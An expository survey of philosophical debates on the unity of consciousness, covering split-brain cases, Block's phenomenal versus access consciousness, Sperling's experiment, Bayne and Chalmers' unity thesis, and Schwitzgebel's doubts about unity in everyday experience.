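# The unity of consciousness and how to count subjects in one system

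## The question and the basic terms

The unity of consciousness is the way the experiences someone has at one moment belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, last revised 2025) gives the example of Mary, a driver waiting at a red light. She sees a line of protesters crossing, feels the warm steering wheel, hears "Goodnight Irene" on the radio and thinks that it is a good day. There is something it is like for her to have each of these experiences, and also something it is like to have them all together. People ordinarily assume that each human body comes with one such unified set of experiences and one subject who has them. In the following cases, it is hard to say how many subjects there are.

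In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese but has memorized a set of rules, written in English, for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters by shape alone. When people give him stories and questions in Chinese, he works out replies in his head that no one can tell from a native speaker's, though he has no idea that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers. Searle used the case as part of his argument that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle also considered and rejected the reply that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese.

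A surgeon cuts a patient's corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to keep severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards the patient drives, holds down a job and seems ordinary to most people. But when an experimenter shows a picture to only one hemisphere, the patient may say they saw nothing while their left hand picks out the matching object.

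Suppose, lastly, that a woman has dissociative identity disorder, a psychiatric condition in which one person presents two or more identities, called alters. She goes to work under one name, and writes letters and spends money under another. When she is back at work, she reports no memory of the letters or the spending.

The question in each of these cases is whether there is a fragmented subject, meaning one subject whose mind is disunified in some respect, or a second subject, meaning another subject in the same body. The cases involve different kinds of disunity. The man produces answers he cannot understand, the patient may have experiences on each side of the cut that nobody has together, and the woman lacks, or says she lacks, memories of things done with her own hands. An argument that settles one case may therefore not settle another. In the woman's case, the memory gap alone is weak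 evidence of a second subject, because people ordinarily forget much of what they themselves have done.

### Conscious states

A mental state is a condition such as believing, wanting, seeing or being in pain. Some mental states are not conscious. For example, a sleeper still believes that Paris is in France. The word "conscious" has more than one meaning when applied to mental states, and *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block 1995) distinguishes two that people often confuse.

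A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Block thought he could not define this without circularity, so he offered a synonym, "experience", and examples such as seeing, smelling and having pains. He defined access consciousness by what a state does. A state is access-conscious when its content, what it represents as being so, is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He did not require control of speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

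Most everyday perceptions are conscious in both senses. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) give the example of seeing a red book. Someone who sees the book can say that it is there, work out that she must have left it there yesterday, and put it back on the shelf. There is also something it is like for her to see it.

To distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, Block described a person deep in conversation who realizes at noon that a deafening pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On his account, she was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access-conscious of it only at noon. The example will persuade only those who accept that she experienced the noise before she noticed it. Someone who thinks unnoticed noise affects the brain without causing any experience will say that both kinds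 of consciousness began at noon.

Block used an imaginary patient to illustrate access without experience. In real cases of blindsight, some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, but guess reliably when an experimenter makes them choose, for example, between a vertical and a horizontal line. They lack access to this information because they cannot use it as a premise or act on it unprompted. Block's imaginary patient learns to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is a horizontal line in his blind field pops into his thoughts, and he reports it, adding that he does not see the line. The thought may well be conscious in both senses, but the visual state that produces it is only access-conscious. Block knew of no actual patient like this and claimed only that one is conceivable.

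The two notions bear differently on how many subjects there are. Access, as Block stressed, is relative to a system. A content is access-conscious because of what the rest of some system can do with it. If one skull holds two systems of reasoning and control, a content may be available to one and not to the other, so asking whether it is access-conscious makes sense only if we specify the system. Experience is not obviously relative in this way. A patient may sincerely deny being in pain while her hand rubs the sore place. The pain may be hers even though she cannot report it, it may belong to another subject, or there may be no pain and the rubbing may be only a reflex. Much of the dispute about second subjects is over how to choose among these three possibilities.

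Block left open the possibility that such a pain exists. He noted that one might suppose each hemisphere of the brain to be phenomenally conscious on its own, and that a subsystem with too little machinery for reasoning or speech would then have experiences without access to them.

Experiments measure access, in that reports, choices and hand movements show which information is available for which purposes. Bayne and Chalmers point out that one might know all of this about a being and still not know what it is like to be that being. So even when two systems fail to share information, it takes a further argument to show that no subject has the corresponding experiences together.

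### Subjects, minds, agents, persons and streams

A subject is whatever has experiences. This definition is meant to leave open whether a subject is an animal, a brain or a soul. It also leaves open what makes something one subject rather than two, since that is the question in dispute.

The terms "mind", "agent" and "person" imply more than "subject" does. A mind is a system of mental states, conscious and unconscious, that act on one another, as when a belief about the weather and a wish to stay dry lead to an intention to take an umbrella. An agent is something that pursues aims. A person, in the sense that matters to courts and to friends, can think of itself as having a past and a future, and other people can hold it to a promise. Even in ordinary cases, one of these terms can apply where another doesn't. A newborn baby presumably has experiences, and so is a subject, long before it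 can promise anything. A company pursues aims, and so is an agent, but few people think it has experiences.

A stream of consciousness is a set of experiences that are unified with one another and with no experience outside the set. The image goes back to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which asks readers to consider all the thoughts present in a lecture room. Each thought belongs with some of the others but not with the rest. A student's boredom, for example, belongs with her view of the blackboard but not with the boredom of the student next to her. James called the gaps between one mind's thoughts and another's "the most absolute breaches in nature". In his example, each person has exactly one mind and one stream of consciousness, so counting persons, minds or streams gives the same total.

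They need not agree, and they may not in a case that James retold. The French psychologist Pierre Janet had a patient, Lucie, who had lost all feeling in one hand. While she was absorbed in conversation with someone else, Janet whispered questions to her and the numb hand wrote replies. When he asked whether she heard him, the hand wrote "No". When he pressed, it wrote that somebody did hear, "Someone other than Lucie". Janet proposed the name Adrienne. From then on, Adrienne told him when he pinched the arm or touched the little finger, which Lucie could not feel.

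By the ordinary standards of law and acquaintance, there was one person, with one birthday and one set of debts. There is some case for counting two agents, because one conversation went on aloud while another went on in writing, and Lucie seemed to have no part in the written one. The number of streams depends on whether anyone felt the pinch. If the hand responded without anyone feeling it, Lucie's stream was the only one. If the pinch was felt, but nobody had that feeling together with Lucie's side of the conversation, there were two. The number of minds depends on how much two systems can have in common and still count as two. This matters here because whoever wrote the replies had Lucie's French and her schooling. Someone could consistently answer "one person, two streams, one mind", but she would need to explain who or what has the second stream.

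The case is weak evidence for a second subject. Janet pressed the name on his correspondent after she first refused, and by his own account she grew more definite once she had it. James believed that secondary selves of this kind were real and had continuous memories. He also noticed that the rudimentary ones closely followed local expectations. People in trance wrote or spoke as cheerful spirits among spiritualists, and as blaspheming demons in a Catholic village.

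### Unity at a time and unity over time

Mary's experiences at the red light are unified at a single time, which philosophers call synchronic unity. Diachronic unity holds between experiences at different times, as when Mary hears the last notes of the song as the end of something she has been hearing for three minutes. One kind of unity can fail without the other failing. A dreamless night interrupts Mary's stream of consciousness for hours, but she never has two simultaneous experiences that fail to belong together.

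This distinction separates the cases. If the woman with two identities has them by turns, there may be a single unified consciousness at every moment, and the puzzle is how Monday's consciousness is related to Tuesday's. For the surgical patient, the puzzle concerns two experiences at the same moment. Janet's account of Lucie, if it is accurate, also describes simultaneous experiences, so it is a poor guide to identities that alternate.

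Most of the recent debate concerns unity at a time. Most of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is about it, and Bayne and Chalmers set unity over time aside. They defend the plausibility of the unity thesis, which holds that, necessarily, any set of conscious states that a subject has at a time is unified. Restricting the thesis to a single time is sensible, because sleep, anaesthesia and forgetting break up everyone's conscious life over time, and hardly anybody thinks they create a new subject. Ordinary life offers no clear example of one subject with two simultaneous experiences that do not belong together, so finding one in a clinical case would be a major discovery.

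### A short history

In 1641 Descartes argued in the *Sixth Meditation* that the mind is not a body, because bodies are always divisible and the mind is "utterly indivisible". A man who loses a foot loses no part of his mind, and willing, understanding and perceiving are not parts of it either, because one and the same mind does all of them. Kant rejected this argument but made unity central to his own theory of knowledge. In the *Transcendental Deduction of the Pure Concepts of the Understanding*, he argued that perceptions and thoughts are all mine only if I can unite them in one consciousness. Otherwise I would have "as many-coloured and diverse a self" as I have perceptions and thoughts. James held that every thought we know of has an owner, and he also denied that separate thoughts could add up to a larger one. In his example, twelve men each think as hard as they can of one word of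 a sentence, but nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however close together the men stand. The topic largely disappeared early in the twentieth century, when behaviourists doubted that science could study the mind and philosophers turned from how a mind ties knowledge together to the smallest elements of knowledge. Commentaries on Kant revived it in the 1960s. In 1971 Nagel's *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* took up the question of what happens to the mind of a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically divided, and Derek Parfit connected the unity of consciousness with personal identity.

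## Phenomenal, access and representational unity

Mary has her experiences at the red light together (phenomenal unity). She can tell a passenger about the protesters and the song in one sentence (access unity). She hears the song as coming from the dashboard and sees the protesters beyond the windscreen, in one space (representational unity). A person might lose one of these kinds of unity and keep the others, and they do not all bear on the number of subjects in the same way.

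### Access unity

Bayne and Chalmers call two of a person's states, with contents P and Q, access-unified if and only if the conjunction P∧Q is available to her for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. For example, someone who sees a book and feels a pain can mention both together, and she can act on both by looking in the book for a remedy. The states are access-unified even if she does neither, as long as she could.

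The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly different definition, on which states are access-unified when their contents are accessible to the same consuming systems. A consuming system is any system that uses information, such as those for speech, planning or forming memories. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. For example, two contents might each be available for speech although nobody could state them together. They would be access-unified on the Encyclopedia's definition but not on Bayne and Chalmers's more demanding one.

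### Phenomenal unity

Two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like for a subject to have both together, and this includes what it is like to have each. Bayne and Chalmers call this inclusion "subsumption". One experience subsumes another when what it is like to have the second is an aspect of what it is like to have the first. Bayne argues in "The Phenomenal Field", the opening chapter of *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010), that a list of someone's experiences at a given moment would be incomplete if it left out that she has them together.

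Anyone who has two experiences is trivially in the state of having both, but Bayne and Chalmers argue that it is a further claim that there is something it is like to be in that state. Beliefs, for example, don't always combine. A man may believe that his dentist expects him at ten on Tuesday, and also believe that his daughter's concert starts at ten on Tuesday, without putting the two together. He has both beliefs but does not believe their conjunction. If experiences always combine, even though beliefs sometimes don't, that is a substantive fact about experience.

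Experiences can be phenomenally unified without affecting one another. A splitting headache may change how a sore shoulder feels. But when someone sees a red book while hearing a bird sing, the two experiences are phenomenally unified even though the person could presumably have had the same visual experience in silence.

Some philosophers doubt that phenomenal unity is a distinct relation over and above the other kinds of unity. According to the Encyclopedia, Christopher Hill introspected for a single experience that included all his others and could not find one. He concluded that when people judge experiences to be unified, they are detecting several different relations, including access unity, that merely resemble one another. Bayne holds that introspection does reveal such an experience. The Encyclopedia adds that Hill's arguments count against particular theories of phenomenal unity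 but do not rule out a general theory.

In *The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, Masrour (2020) holds that having a set of experiences together feels different from having the same experiences apart. He classes anyone who explains the difference in other terms, such as a failure of access, as a sceptic. The dispute matters for interpreting experiments. If the unity of experiences were only joint access to them, a failure of joint access would settle whether the person still had the experiences together.

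A different difficulty comes from Michael Tye, who holds that a person has only one experience between waking and falling asleep, so there are never two experiences to unify. Bayne objects in *Phenomenal Unity*, the second chapter of his book, that we need some way to say that a day contained one headache in the morning and another at night. Tye can call them two stages of one experience, but Bayne thinks that such stages differ from experiences only in name. The dispute makes little difference to counting subjects, because we can ask whether two simultaneous stages, or two parts of what someone experiences, are unified, just as we can ask whether two experiences are.

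### Representational unity

Two states are representationally unified when their contents are integrated with each other. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with Mary, who sees protesters and hears a song. She knows that there are protesters and a song as directly as she knows either part, without having to note each separately and infer the conjunction. By contrast, someone who finds milk in the fridge and then bread in the cupboard has to combine the two findings in thought.

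Bayne uses "representational unity" more broadly and treats it as a matter of degree. People see colours and shapes as belonging to objects, and objects as arranged in a scene. Thoughts are more unified if they are consistent, and more unified still if they share a theme. Integration can also produce something that neither part contains. In a later chapter, *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Bayne imagines someone with one experience of the letters "cob" and another of the letters "web". If she knows the word and integrates the two experiences, she sees "cobweb".

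### Objectual, spatial and subject unity

Objectual unity is a special case of representational unity. Two experiences are objectually unified when a person experiences them as directed at a single thing, as when she sees the redness and the rectangular shape of one book. The book need not exist, since she could hallucinate it. Having the same cause is not enough to unify two experiences in this way. If an echo makes a car's engine seem to be behind her while she sees the car in front of her, her experiences of the sound and the shape are not objectually unified.

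In neuroscience, the binding problem is the question of how the brain matches features that it processes in different places, so that a person reports a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle. Bayne and Chalmers, following others, divide it into the problem of how the brain brings the information together for use in speech and action, and the problem of why the person experiences the features as belonging to one object. Solving the first might not solve the second.

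Two experiences are spatially unified when they represent things as parts of the same space. Someone who sees a car to the left of a tree and hears a siren much farther off has three spatially unified experiences. Bayne and Chalmers think that not all experiences are spatially unified, because melancholy or a thought about philosophy does not obviously represent anything as located in space. Chomanski (2016), in *The Spatial Structure of Unified Consciousness*, argues instead that every experience has some spatial character. Even if he is right, a shared space is not enough for phenomenal unity, because two people on the same pavement may both see the car to the left of the tree without anyone having both of their experiences together.

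Two experiences are subject-unified when the same subject has them at the same time. Mary's sight of the protesters and her enjoyment of the warm steering wheel are subject-unified because she has both at once. All of a subject's simultaneous experiences are subject-unified by definition. Subject unity does not help us count subjects, because to know whether two experiences in one skull are subject-unified, we would already have to know whether they belong to one subject or two.

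### Sperling's experiment

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters at people for a fraction of a second. He asked them to report either the whole display or a single row, which a tone indicated after the letters had vanished. According to Bayne and Chalmers, people correctly reported an average of about 4.5 of the twelve letters when asked for the whole display, and about 3.3 of the four letters when asked for a single row, whichever row it was.

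People learned which row to report from a tone played after the letters had gone, so they could not have looked at only that row. Just before the tone, therefore, about 3.3 letters were available in each of the three rows, or about ten in total. When asked for all the letters, people could report fewer than half that number.

Bayne and Chalmers explain the gap by an access bottleneck, a limit on how much information can pass through at one time. Suppose P is what a subject can report of the top row and Q is what she can report of the middle row. Each is about 3.3 letters, so together they are about 6.6. If the bottleneck lets through about 4.5 letters, either can pass alone, but P∧Q cannot. She is access-conscious of each row but not of both together, so her states are not access-unified.

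This reading goes a little beyond the data, because Sperling measured only report. Bayne and Chalmers presume that people could also use a single row, but not two rows jointly, to reason and to control their behavior. They also mention another interpretation, on which the person briefly has access to the whole display but loses it while reporting. By the time she has named four letters, the others may be gone. On that interpretation, her states were access-unified until she began to speak.

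Bayne and Chalmers do not need to rule this out, because they are arguing against the claim that, necessarily, any two access-conscious states of one subject are access-unified. A single possible counterexample would refute that claim. A mind with this kind of bottleneck is clearly possible, and is even what we would expect of a system with limited resources. Their argument against the necessity claim is therefore hard to reject, but it does not show how often such failures occur in real people.

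### From access to experience

Some participants say that, before the tone, they saw all twelve letters in the display. Perhaps they did, or perhaps they saw only a hazy patch where each letter was. Bayne and Chalmers argue that phenomenal unity holds either way, because the participants experienced all twelve together, whether as sharp letters or as hazy patches.

An opponent could claim that each letter looked sharp while the display as a whole looked hazy. If so, no experience of the whole would include the sharp experiences, and phenomenal unity would fail. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to believe this, and their argument does not require them to refute it. If it is merely coherent that the person saw the letters together but could report only a few at a time, then access disunity does not entail phenomenal disunity.

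They think it somewhat more plausible that people did experience all twelve letters in detail, which would mean that the participants were phenomenally conscious of more than they could report at once. But the participants' testimony is not decisive. The Encyclopedia notes that introspection may have bottlenecks of its own and may fail to detect disunity. A person who has a general impression of having seen every letter cannot check it letter by letter.

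Access disunity can be evidence of phenomenal disunity without entailing it, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection. Bayne and Chalmers had suggested that split-brain patients might have a unified experience of things they cannot report together. Bayne later gave up this account, and in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) he defended one on which consciousness switches between the hemispheres. According to the Encyclopedia, one of his reasons was that access disunity is the strongest behavioural evidence of phenomenal disunity. If researchers always set it aside, they would have almost no evidence that a person's experiences were disunified.

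In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Bayne proposes that if two simultaneous experiences are phenomenally unified, then, other things being equal, their contents will be available to the same consuming systems. An argument for phenomenal disunity must therefore show that both experiences exist, that their contents are not available to the same systems, and that nothing else explains the difference.

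Bottlenecks are one alternative explanation to phenomenal disunity, and they are more likely when the contents are large. Twelve letters are a lot to hold in mind, so Sperling's results are poor evidence of phenomenal disunity. Timing can also matter. When two signals arrive in quick succession and call for different responses, people are almost always slower to respond to the second. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, shrinks when people can group the two signals as aspects of one object. A third possibility is that the two states are of different kinds. A thought may affect what someone goes on to believe in ways that a raw visual impression cannot, even if she has both together.

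These exceptions limit how far the argument from Sperling's experiment extends. His participants could report any row, so every row was available for speech. In a split-brain patient, a picture shown to one hemisphere may not be available for speech at all. An ordinary person could easily name a cat and a dog shown together, and Bayne and Chalmers attribute the patient's failure to do so to a disconnection, not to the amount of information. Phenomenal unity might survive a disconnection, but Sperling's results give little reason to think that it does.

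Access is also rarely all or nothing. Bayne imagines a creature with five consuming systems, in which one experience is available to the first four and another to the last four. Only three systems can use both. Bayne doubts that phenomenal unity comes in degrees, so he treats shared access as evidence of whether the experiences are unified, not as a measure of how unified they are. In his view, the fewer systems that can use both, the stronger the reason to think that the experiences are not phenomenally unified.

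Isolation also weakens the evidence that a state is conscious. The psychologist Anthony Marcel asked people with no cognitive impairment to report a brief light by blinking, pressing a button and saying "yes", all at once. On a single trial someone might press the button but fail to say "yes", and people often did not notice the mismatch. Bayne takes the fact that the light prompted only some of the responses as a reason to doubt that the person consciously saw it. So a more isolated state is less likely to be phenomenally unified with the person's other experiences if it is conscious, but there is also weaker evidence that it is conscious at all.

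### Can one kind of unity hold without another?

Bayne and Chalmers prefer to read Sperling's experiment as a case of phenomenal unity without access unity, in which participants saw all the letters together but could report only some of them together. Anyone who thinks people experience only what they can report will reject the example.

The Encyclopedia illustrates access unity without phenomenal unity with a zombie duplicate of Mary. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences. Zombie Mary could mention the protesters and the song in one sentence and use both in reasoning, without experiencing anything. The example works only for those who find zombies conceivable, and it involves no experiences that could have been unified. A closer example would be two separate streams of consciousness in one head, each sending a summary to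 a shared speech system. The mouth could then say "a cat and a dog" although nobody had seen both. The definitions don't rule this out, but it is an invented case, not a clinical finding.

Representational unity often fails to some degree while phenomenal and access unity hold. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured them still sees the lines as unequal but judges them to be equal. These states conflict, so they are not fully integrated, but she can report both together, and there is something it is like to have the judgement while the illusion persists. In a more severe example, patients with integrative agnosia no longer experience objects as coherent wholes, but Bayne sees every reason to suspect that their experiences remain phenomenally unified.

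Failures of integration are therefore only moderate evidence of phenomenal disunity, and Bayne allows for exceptions, much as he does with failures of access. A person who cannot recognize elephants will not combine a view of the front of an elephant with a view of the back, even if her experience is unified. People may also lack the time or attention to combine what they see. In delirium or extreme drowsiness, they may be unable to integrate things they would integrate easily when fully awake.

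It is less clear whether experiences can be representationally unified without being phenomenally unified. Bayne's example of "cobweb" suggests that they cannot, at least for that kind of integration, because it is hard to see how anyone could experience the whole word if nobody has the experiences of "cob" and "web" together. Tye goes further and explains the unity of experience as the unity of what a person experiences, so on his theory neither kind of unity could exist without the other. Bayne rejects a related theory, on which experiences are unified because their contents combine into a conjunction, but he agrees that the contents of unified experiences typically combine.

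Whether representational unity guarantees access unity depends on the definition. It does if representational unity means that the conjunction is available without inference, but not if it means only that contents are integrated. For example, Sperling's participants may have seen the letters as arranged in a single grid and still have been unable to report two full rows.

### What each kind of disunity implies about the number of subjects

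Access disunity alone is not a reason to count a second subject. Nobody counts three subjects in each of Sperling's participants, one for each row, or two in each of Marcel's volunteers, one who blinked and one who pressed the button.

Representational disunity implies even less about the number of subjects. A person can hold inconsistent beliefs, or see things in ways they know to be false, and still be one subject. Agreement between representations does not show that there is only one subject either, since two people looking at the same red book may represent it in matching ways.

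Phenomenal unity bears more directly on the number of subjects. If two experiences are phenomenally unified, there is something it is like for someone to have both, so at least one subject has both. If two simultaneous experiences in one body are not phenomenally unified, that body's experiences do not form a single stream of consciousness. Whether there is also more than one subject depends on what a subject is. For most of his book, Bayne counts each human being as one subject. By that count, the body would house one subject with a disunified consciousness, and the unity thesis would be false. *On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* rejects this use of "subject" and argues that every plausible definition makes the unity thesis trivially true. If so, phenomenally disunified experiences could never belong to one subject, and the body would house at least two subjects.

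## The thesis that a subject's experiences are necessarily unified

Bayne and Chalmers defend a version of the unity thesis on which, necessarily, any set of phenomenal states that a subject has at a time is phenomenally unified. A phenomenal state is a state of having an experience with a certain character, such as tasting coffee or feeling a sharp pain. The thesis matters for counting subjects because it rules out one subject having two simultaneous experiences that are not phenomenally unified. If that were possible, finding such a pair of experiences in one body would not show that the body houses a second subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano had already argued that all of a person's conscious states at a time are unified with one another, and perhaps must be.

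### Pairs of experiences and the total state

Bayne and Chalmers also state a pairwise thesis, which covers any two of a subject's experiences, and a total thesis, which covers all of them together. The pairwise thesis looks much weaker, but it implies unity among more than two experiences. Suppose that Mary, at her red light, sees the protesters, hears the song, feels the warm steering wheel and thinks that it is a good day. The pairwise thesis implies that one phenomenal state subsumes the sight and the song, and that another subsumes the warmth and the thought. Mary has both of these larger states, so the thesis also implies that a further state subsumes them, along with all four experiences.

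The last step assumes that subsumption is transitive, meaning that if A subsumes B and B subsumes C, then A subsumes C. Repeating the steps covers any finite number of experiences but never an infinite number, so the pairwise thesis does not obviously imply the general one. The total thesis does imply the general one, because a state that subsumes all of Mary's experiences also subsumes the members of any smaller set of them. Bayne and Chalmers think that the total thesis best captures the intuition that consciousness is unified. On this thesis, a conscious subject at any time has a total phenomenal state, which is what it is like to be that subject at that time.

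They offer a test for when one experience subsumes another, or includes it as an aspect. Experience A subsumes experience B when what it is like to have both together is the same as what it is like to have A. For example, let A be the experience of seeing a red book while hearing a bird sing, and B the experience of hearing the bird. Someone who has A already hears the bird, so B adds nothing. B does not subsume A, because B does not include seeing the book. Every experience subsumes itself, and a sharp pain subsumes the less specific state of being in pain.

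The thesis is compatible with experiences changing one another, because it requires a person's total state to include only the experiences the person has at that moment. For example, a red book may look different when a car is moving behind it, so the experience of the book alone is not part of the experience of the book and the car. The total state then has to include the experience of the book with the car there, but not the experience of the book alone.

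### Why the thesis is not trivial

The claim that a conjunction of a subject's experiences is itself an experience is substantive, even though it can seem that the experiences could not fail to combine. As the beliefs about the dentist and the concert illustrate, a conjunction of states need not be a state of the same kind. Bayne and Chalmers also mention states of talking with someone. If a man with a telephone at each ear is talking with his sister and with his bank manager, he is in two states of talking with some individual, but their conjunction is not another such state, because there is no individual he talks with if and only if he talks with both.

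The thesis can therefore be stated in terms of entailment. One state entails another when a subject cannot be in the first without being in the second. Let C be the conjunction of all of Mary's phenomenal states, so that someone is in C if and only if she is in every one of them. Suppose that Mary has a total phenomenal state, T, which entails each of her phenomenal states. T then entails C, and C entails T because T is itself one of the states in the conjunction. If states that entail each other are the same state, T is C. Mary therefore has a total phenomenal state if and only if C is a phenomenal state, that is, if there is something it is like to be in C.

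Entailment differs slightly from subsumption. If a certain ache in the shoulder could occur only alongside a splitting headache, the ache would entail the headache without including it. Bayne and Chalmers think this does not undermine the logical version. If a subject's experiences do not depend on one another in this way, and no two are exactly alike, a state that entailed all the others would also subsume them. If such a subject's experiences must be unified, Bayne and Chalmers see no reason why dependence between experiences would make disunity possible. If anything, dependence would tie the experiences more closely together.

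Bayne and Chalmers argue that the thesis conflicts with several serious theories of consciousness, which it could not do if it were trivial. On David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious if and only if the person has a suitable thought that she is in it. Mary could think "I see protesters" and also think "I hear a song" without thinking "I see protesters and hear a song". Her seeing and her hearing would then each be conscious without their conjunction being conscious. A similar problem arises for theories on which a state is conscious because its content is available for report and control, since Sperling's results suggest that two contents can each be available when their conjunction is not.

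Defenders of these theories could deny the unity thesis or claim only that it usually holds. They could also stipulate that conjunctions of conscious states count as conscious, but this would make unity a matter of definition. Bayne and Chalmers regard the conflict as a reason to doubt the theories, but someone with independent evidence for one of the theories could just as reasonably doubt the thesis instead.

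### Bayne's account of experiences and their parts

In *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne develops subsumption into a relation of whole to part. On this view, Mary's experiences of seeing the protesters and hearing the song are unified because both are parts of a single experience. He doesn't find it strange that an experience can have other experiences as parts, since a battle can contain smaller battles and an argument can contain other arguments.

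This account needs a way of telling one experience from another. Bayne takes an experience to be a subject's having a phenomenal property at a time, so two experiences must differ in who has them, when they occur or what they are like. Someone who sees blue on the left and blue on the right has two experiences, because the most specific description of each includes a location. When someone sees and feels an ant crawl across her skin, Bayne counts one experience of the motion, supported by two kinds of perceptual processing, though many people would count two.

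A rival approach counts experiences by the brain events that produce or carry them. Bayne objects that nobody has given a clear account of what these carriers are, and that experiences are states of whole organisms, not of hemispheres or other parts of brains. Suppose each hemisphere of one brain produces pain, and the pain is exactly alike in both. By Bayne's method, there is one pain if there is one subject and two if there are two. So we can't work out the number of subjects by counting the pains first.

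James's example of the twelve men, each thinking of one word, could be used to object that experiences can't be parts of a larger experience. Bayne agrees that combining experiences of words doesn't produce an understanding of the sentence. But he is explaining what it is to have the experiences together, and a person can have experiences of twelve words together without grasping what they jointly mean. The Encyclopedia adds that the thoughts in James's example belong to twelve subjects. A defender of experiential parts doesn't have to claim that subjects can combine, because all the parts of Mary's experience are hers.

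Searle has a different worry, that talk of parts makes consciousness sound like a wall built from separate bricks. He thinks a sight or a sound is instead a modification of one underlying field of consciousness. Bayne also doubts that consciousness is built from separate experiences, but points out that a whole can have parts without being built from them. He holds that the total experience is more fundamental than the experiences within it.

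Bayne and Chalmers suggested that a view of this kind might explain why unity is necessary. If simple experiences exist only as aspects of a total state, no experience could occur outside one. They call the idea highly speculative. It would show that every experience belongs to some total state, but not that one subject cannot have two total states at once.

### Subjects as organisms and necessity as biological

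Bayne's version of the thesis defines a subject biologically, as an animal of some sort. This keeps the thesis from being true by definition, because we can usually count animals without knowing how their experiences are related. The definition works less well in disputed cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Consciousness* point out that it is not obvious how many animals there are when a surgeon has divided a brain. The notes also question why the thesis should be about animals at all, if its purpose is to express the idea that unity is part of the essence of consciousness.

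"Necessarily" also has a special meaning in Bayne's version. The necessity is biological and depends on an organism's design specifications. One might similarly say that a human heart must have four chambers, although some babies are born with hearts that do not. Bayne does not claim that disunity would be a contradiction, or that the laws of nature exclude it.

In *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity*, Masrour asks whether this notion is stable. Bayne writes that the mechanisms of consciousness always produce unified experiences, but he also allows that new surgery or further evolution might divide a stream of consciousness. Masrour asks what sort of connection consciousness has to unity if that connection can break.

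According to the Encyclopedia, Bayne holds that split-brain patients would not refute the thesis even if their experiences were disunified, because the necessity he has in mind concerns how human beings are designed to work. But this makes the thesis less useful for counting subjects. If surgery can leave one human being with disunified experiences, then finding such experiences in a patient does not show that there are two subjects. That conclusion requires the stronger thesis that no subject could have disunified experiences under any circumstances.

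### Three premises in support of the thesis

The case that Bayne and Chalmers make, together with Bayne's later work, rests on three premises:

1. When people introspect, they find that their simultaneous experiences are unified.
2. It seems inconceivable that a subject should have two simultaneous experiences without having them together.
3. No actual case clearly refutes the thesis.

These premises do not entail the thesis. Bayne and Chalmers say they are not certain of it, but they claim that it is plausible and that no argument against it is decisive. Some of the premises support the thesis more than others. In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne traces its plausibility largely to introspection.

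### What introspection can show

Hill reports that he cannot find one experience that includes all his others. This directly challenges the first premise, and it is hard to see how a third person could decide between his report and Bayne's. The Encyclopedia describes another argument against the all-encompassing experience. If experiences are partly distinguished by what they are experiences of, one that included everything Mary is conscious of would need a single object made up of the protesters, the warmth, the song and the day, and there is probably no such object. Bayne can avoid this argument because he distinguishes experiences by what they are like, not by their objects.

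Even people who agree with Bayne may not have surveyed their whole consciousness. Masrour thinks introspection is plausibly limited by working memory, which holds only a few items at once. Mary might notice that she hears the song together with seeing the protesters, then that she hears it together with feeling the steering wheel, and conclude that all her experiences are unified. Her conclusion may be correct, but it would go beyond what she observed in any single act of introspection.

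Separate streams raise a more serious difficulty, because introspection gives some evidence that the experiences a person notices are unified, but much weaker evidence that these are all the experiences in her body. Nobody can detect by introspection that her experiences are not unified with a stranger's, because she cannot introspect the stranger's experiences at all. If one human body housed two separate streams, someone introspecting within one might be equally unable to detect the other. She would find that all the experiences she noticed were unified, just as she would if they were the only ones in the body.

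### Is disunity common in ordinary life?

Philosophers who doubt the thesis usually look for exceptions in clinical cases. Schwitzgebel, in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience* (2024), suggests that disunity may be ordinary in healthy people. He describes driving absent-mindedly along a familiar road. He has visual experiences of the road, feels his hands on the wheel and has conscious thoughts about a philosophical problem. The view of the road affects his hands but has little or no effect on his thoughts. He asks why we should believe that he has all three experiences together.

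If an absent-minded driver introspects to find out whether his experiences are unified, he may find that they are. But he is then no longer driving absent-mindedly, and introspecting may have unified the experiences. Schwitzgebel compares this to a young child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever she opens the door to check.

Recalling an earlier moment when one was not introspecting may not solve this problem, because a unified memory may combine experiences that were separate when they occurred, just as three balls now in someone's hand may have been apart a moment ago. Schwitzgebel also tried to catch his own experience unprepared a few times over a week, and found it difficult to tell whether it had been unified. He thinks that a random beeper, which prompts someone to recall what she was experiencing just before it sounded, would be better than casual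 recollection.

This argument weakens the first premise, but it is not direct evidence that ordinary experience is disunified. One of Schwitzgebel's readers proposed the opposite, that experience is always unified and introspection breaks it up. Schwitzgebel replied that such disagreement suggests either that the answer is not obvious or that people differ.

Schwitzgebel's positive reason for suspecting disunity is that the mind's processes run fairly independently of one another. This is only modest evidence, because someone can see a book and hear a bird together even if neither experience affects the other. The absent-minded driver could presumably report both the road and his philosophical problem in one sentence if a passenger asked, in which case his states would be access-unified even before anyone asked. Schwitzgebel leans towards thinking that ordinary experiences are unified to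 some degree.

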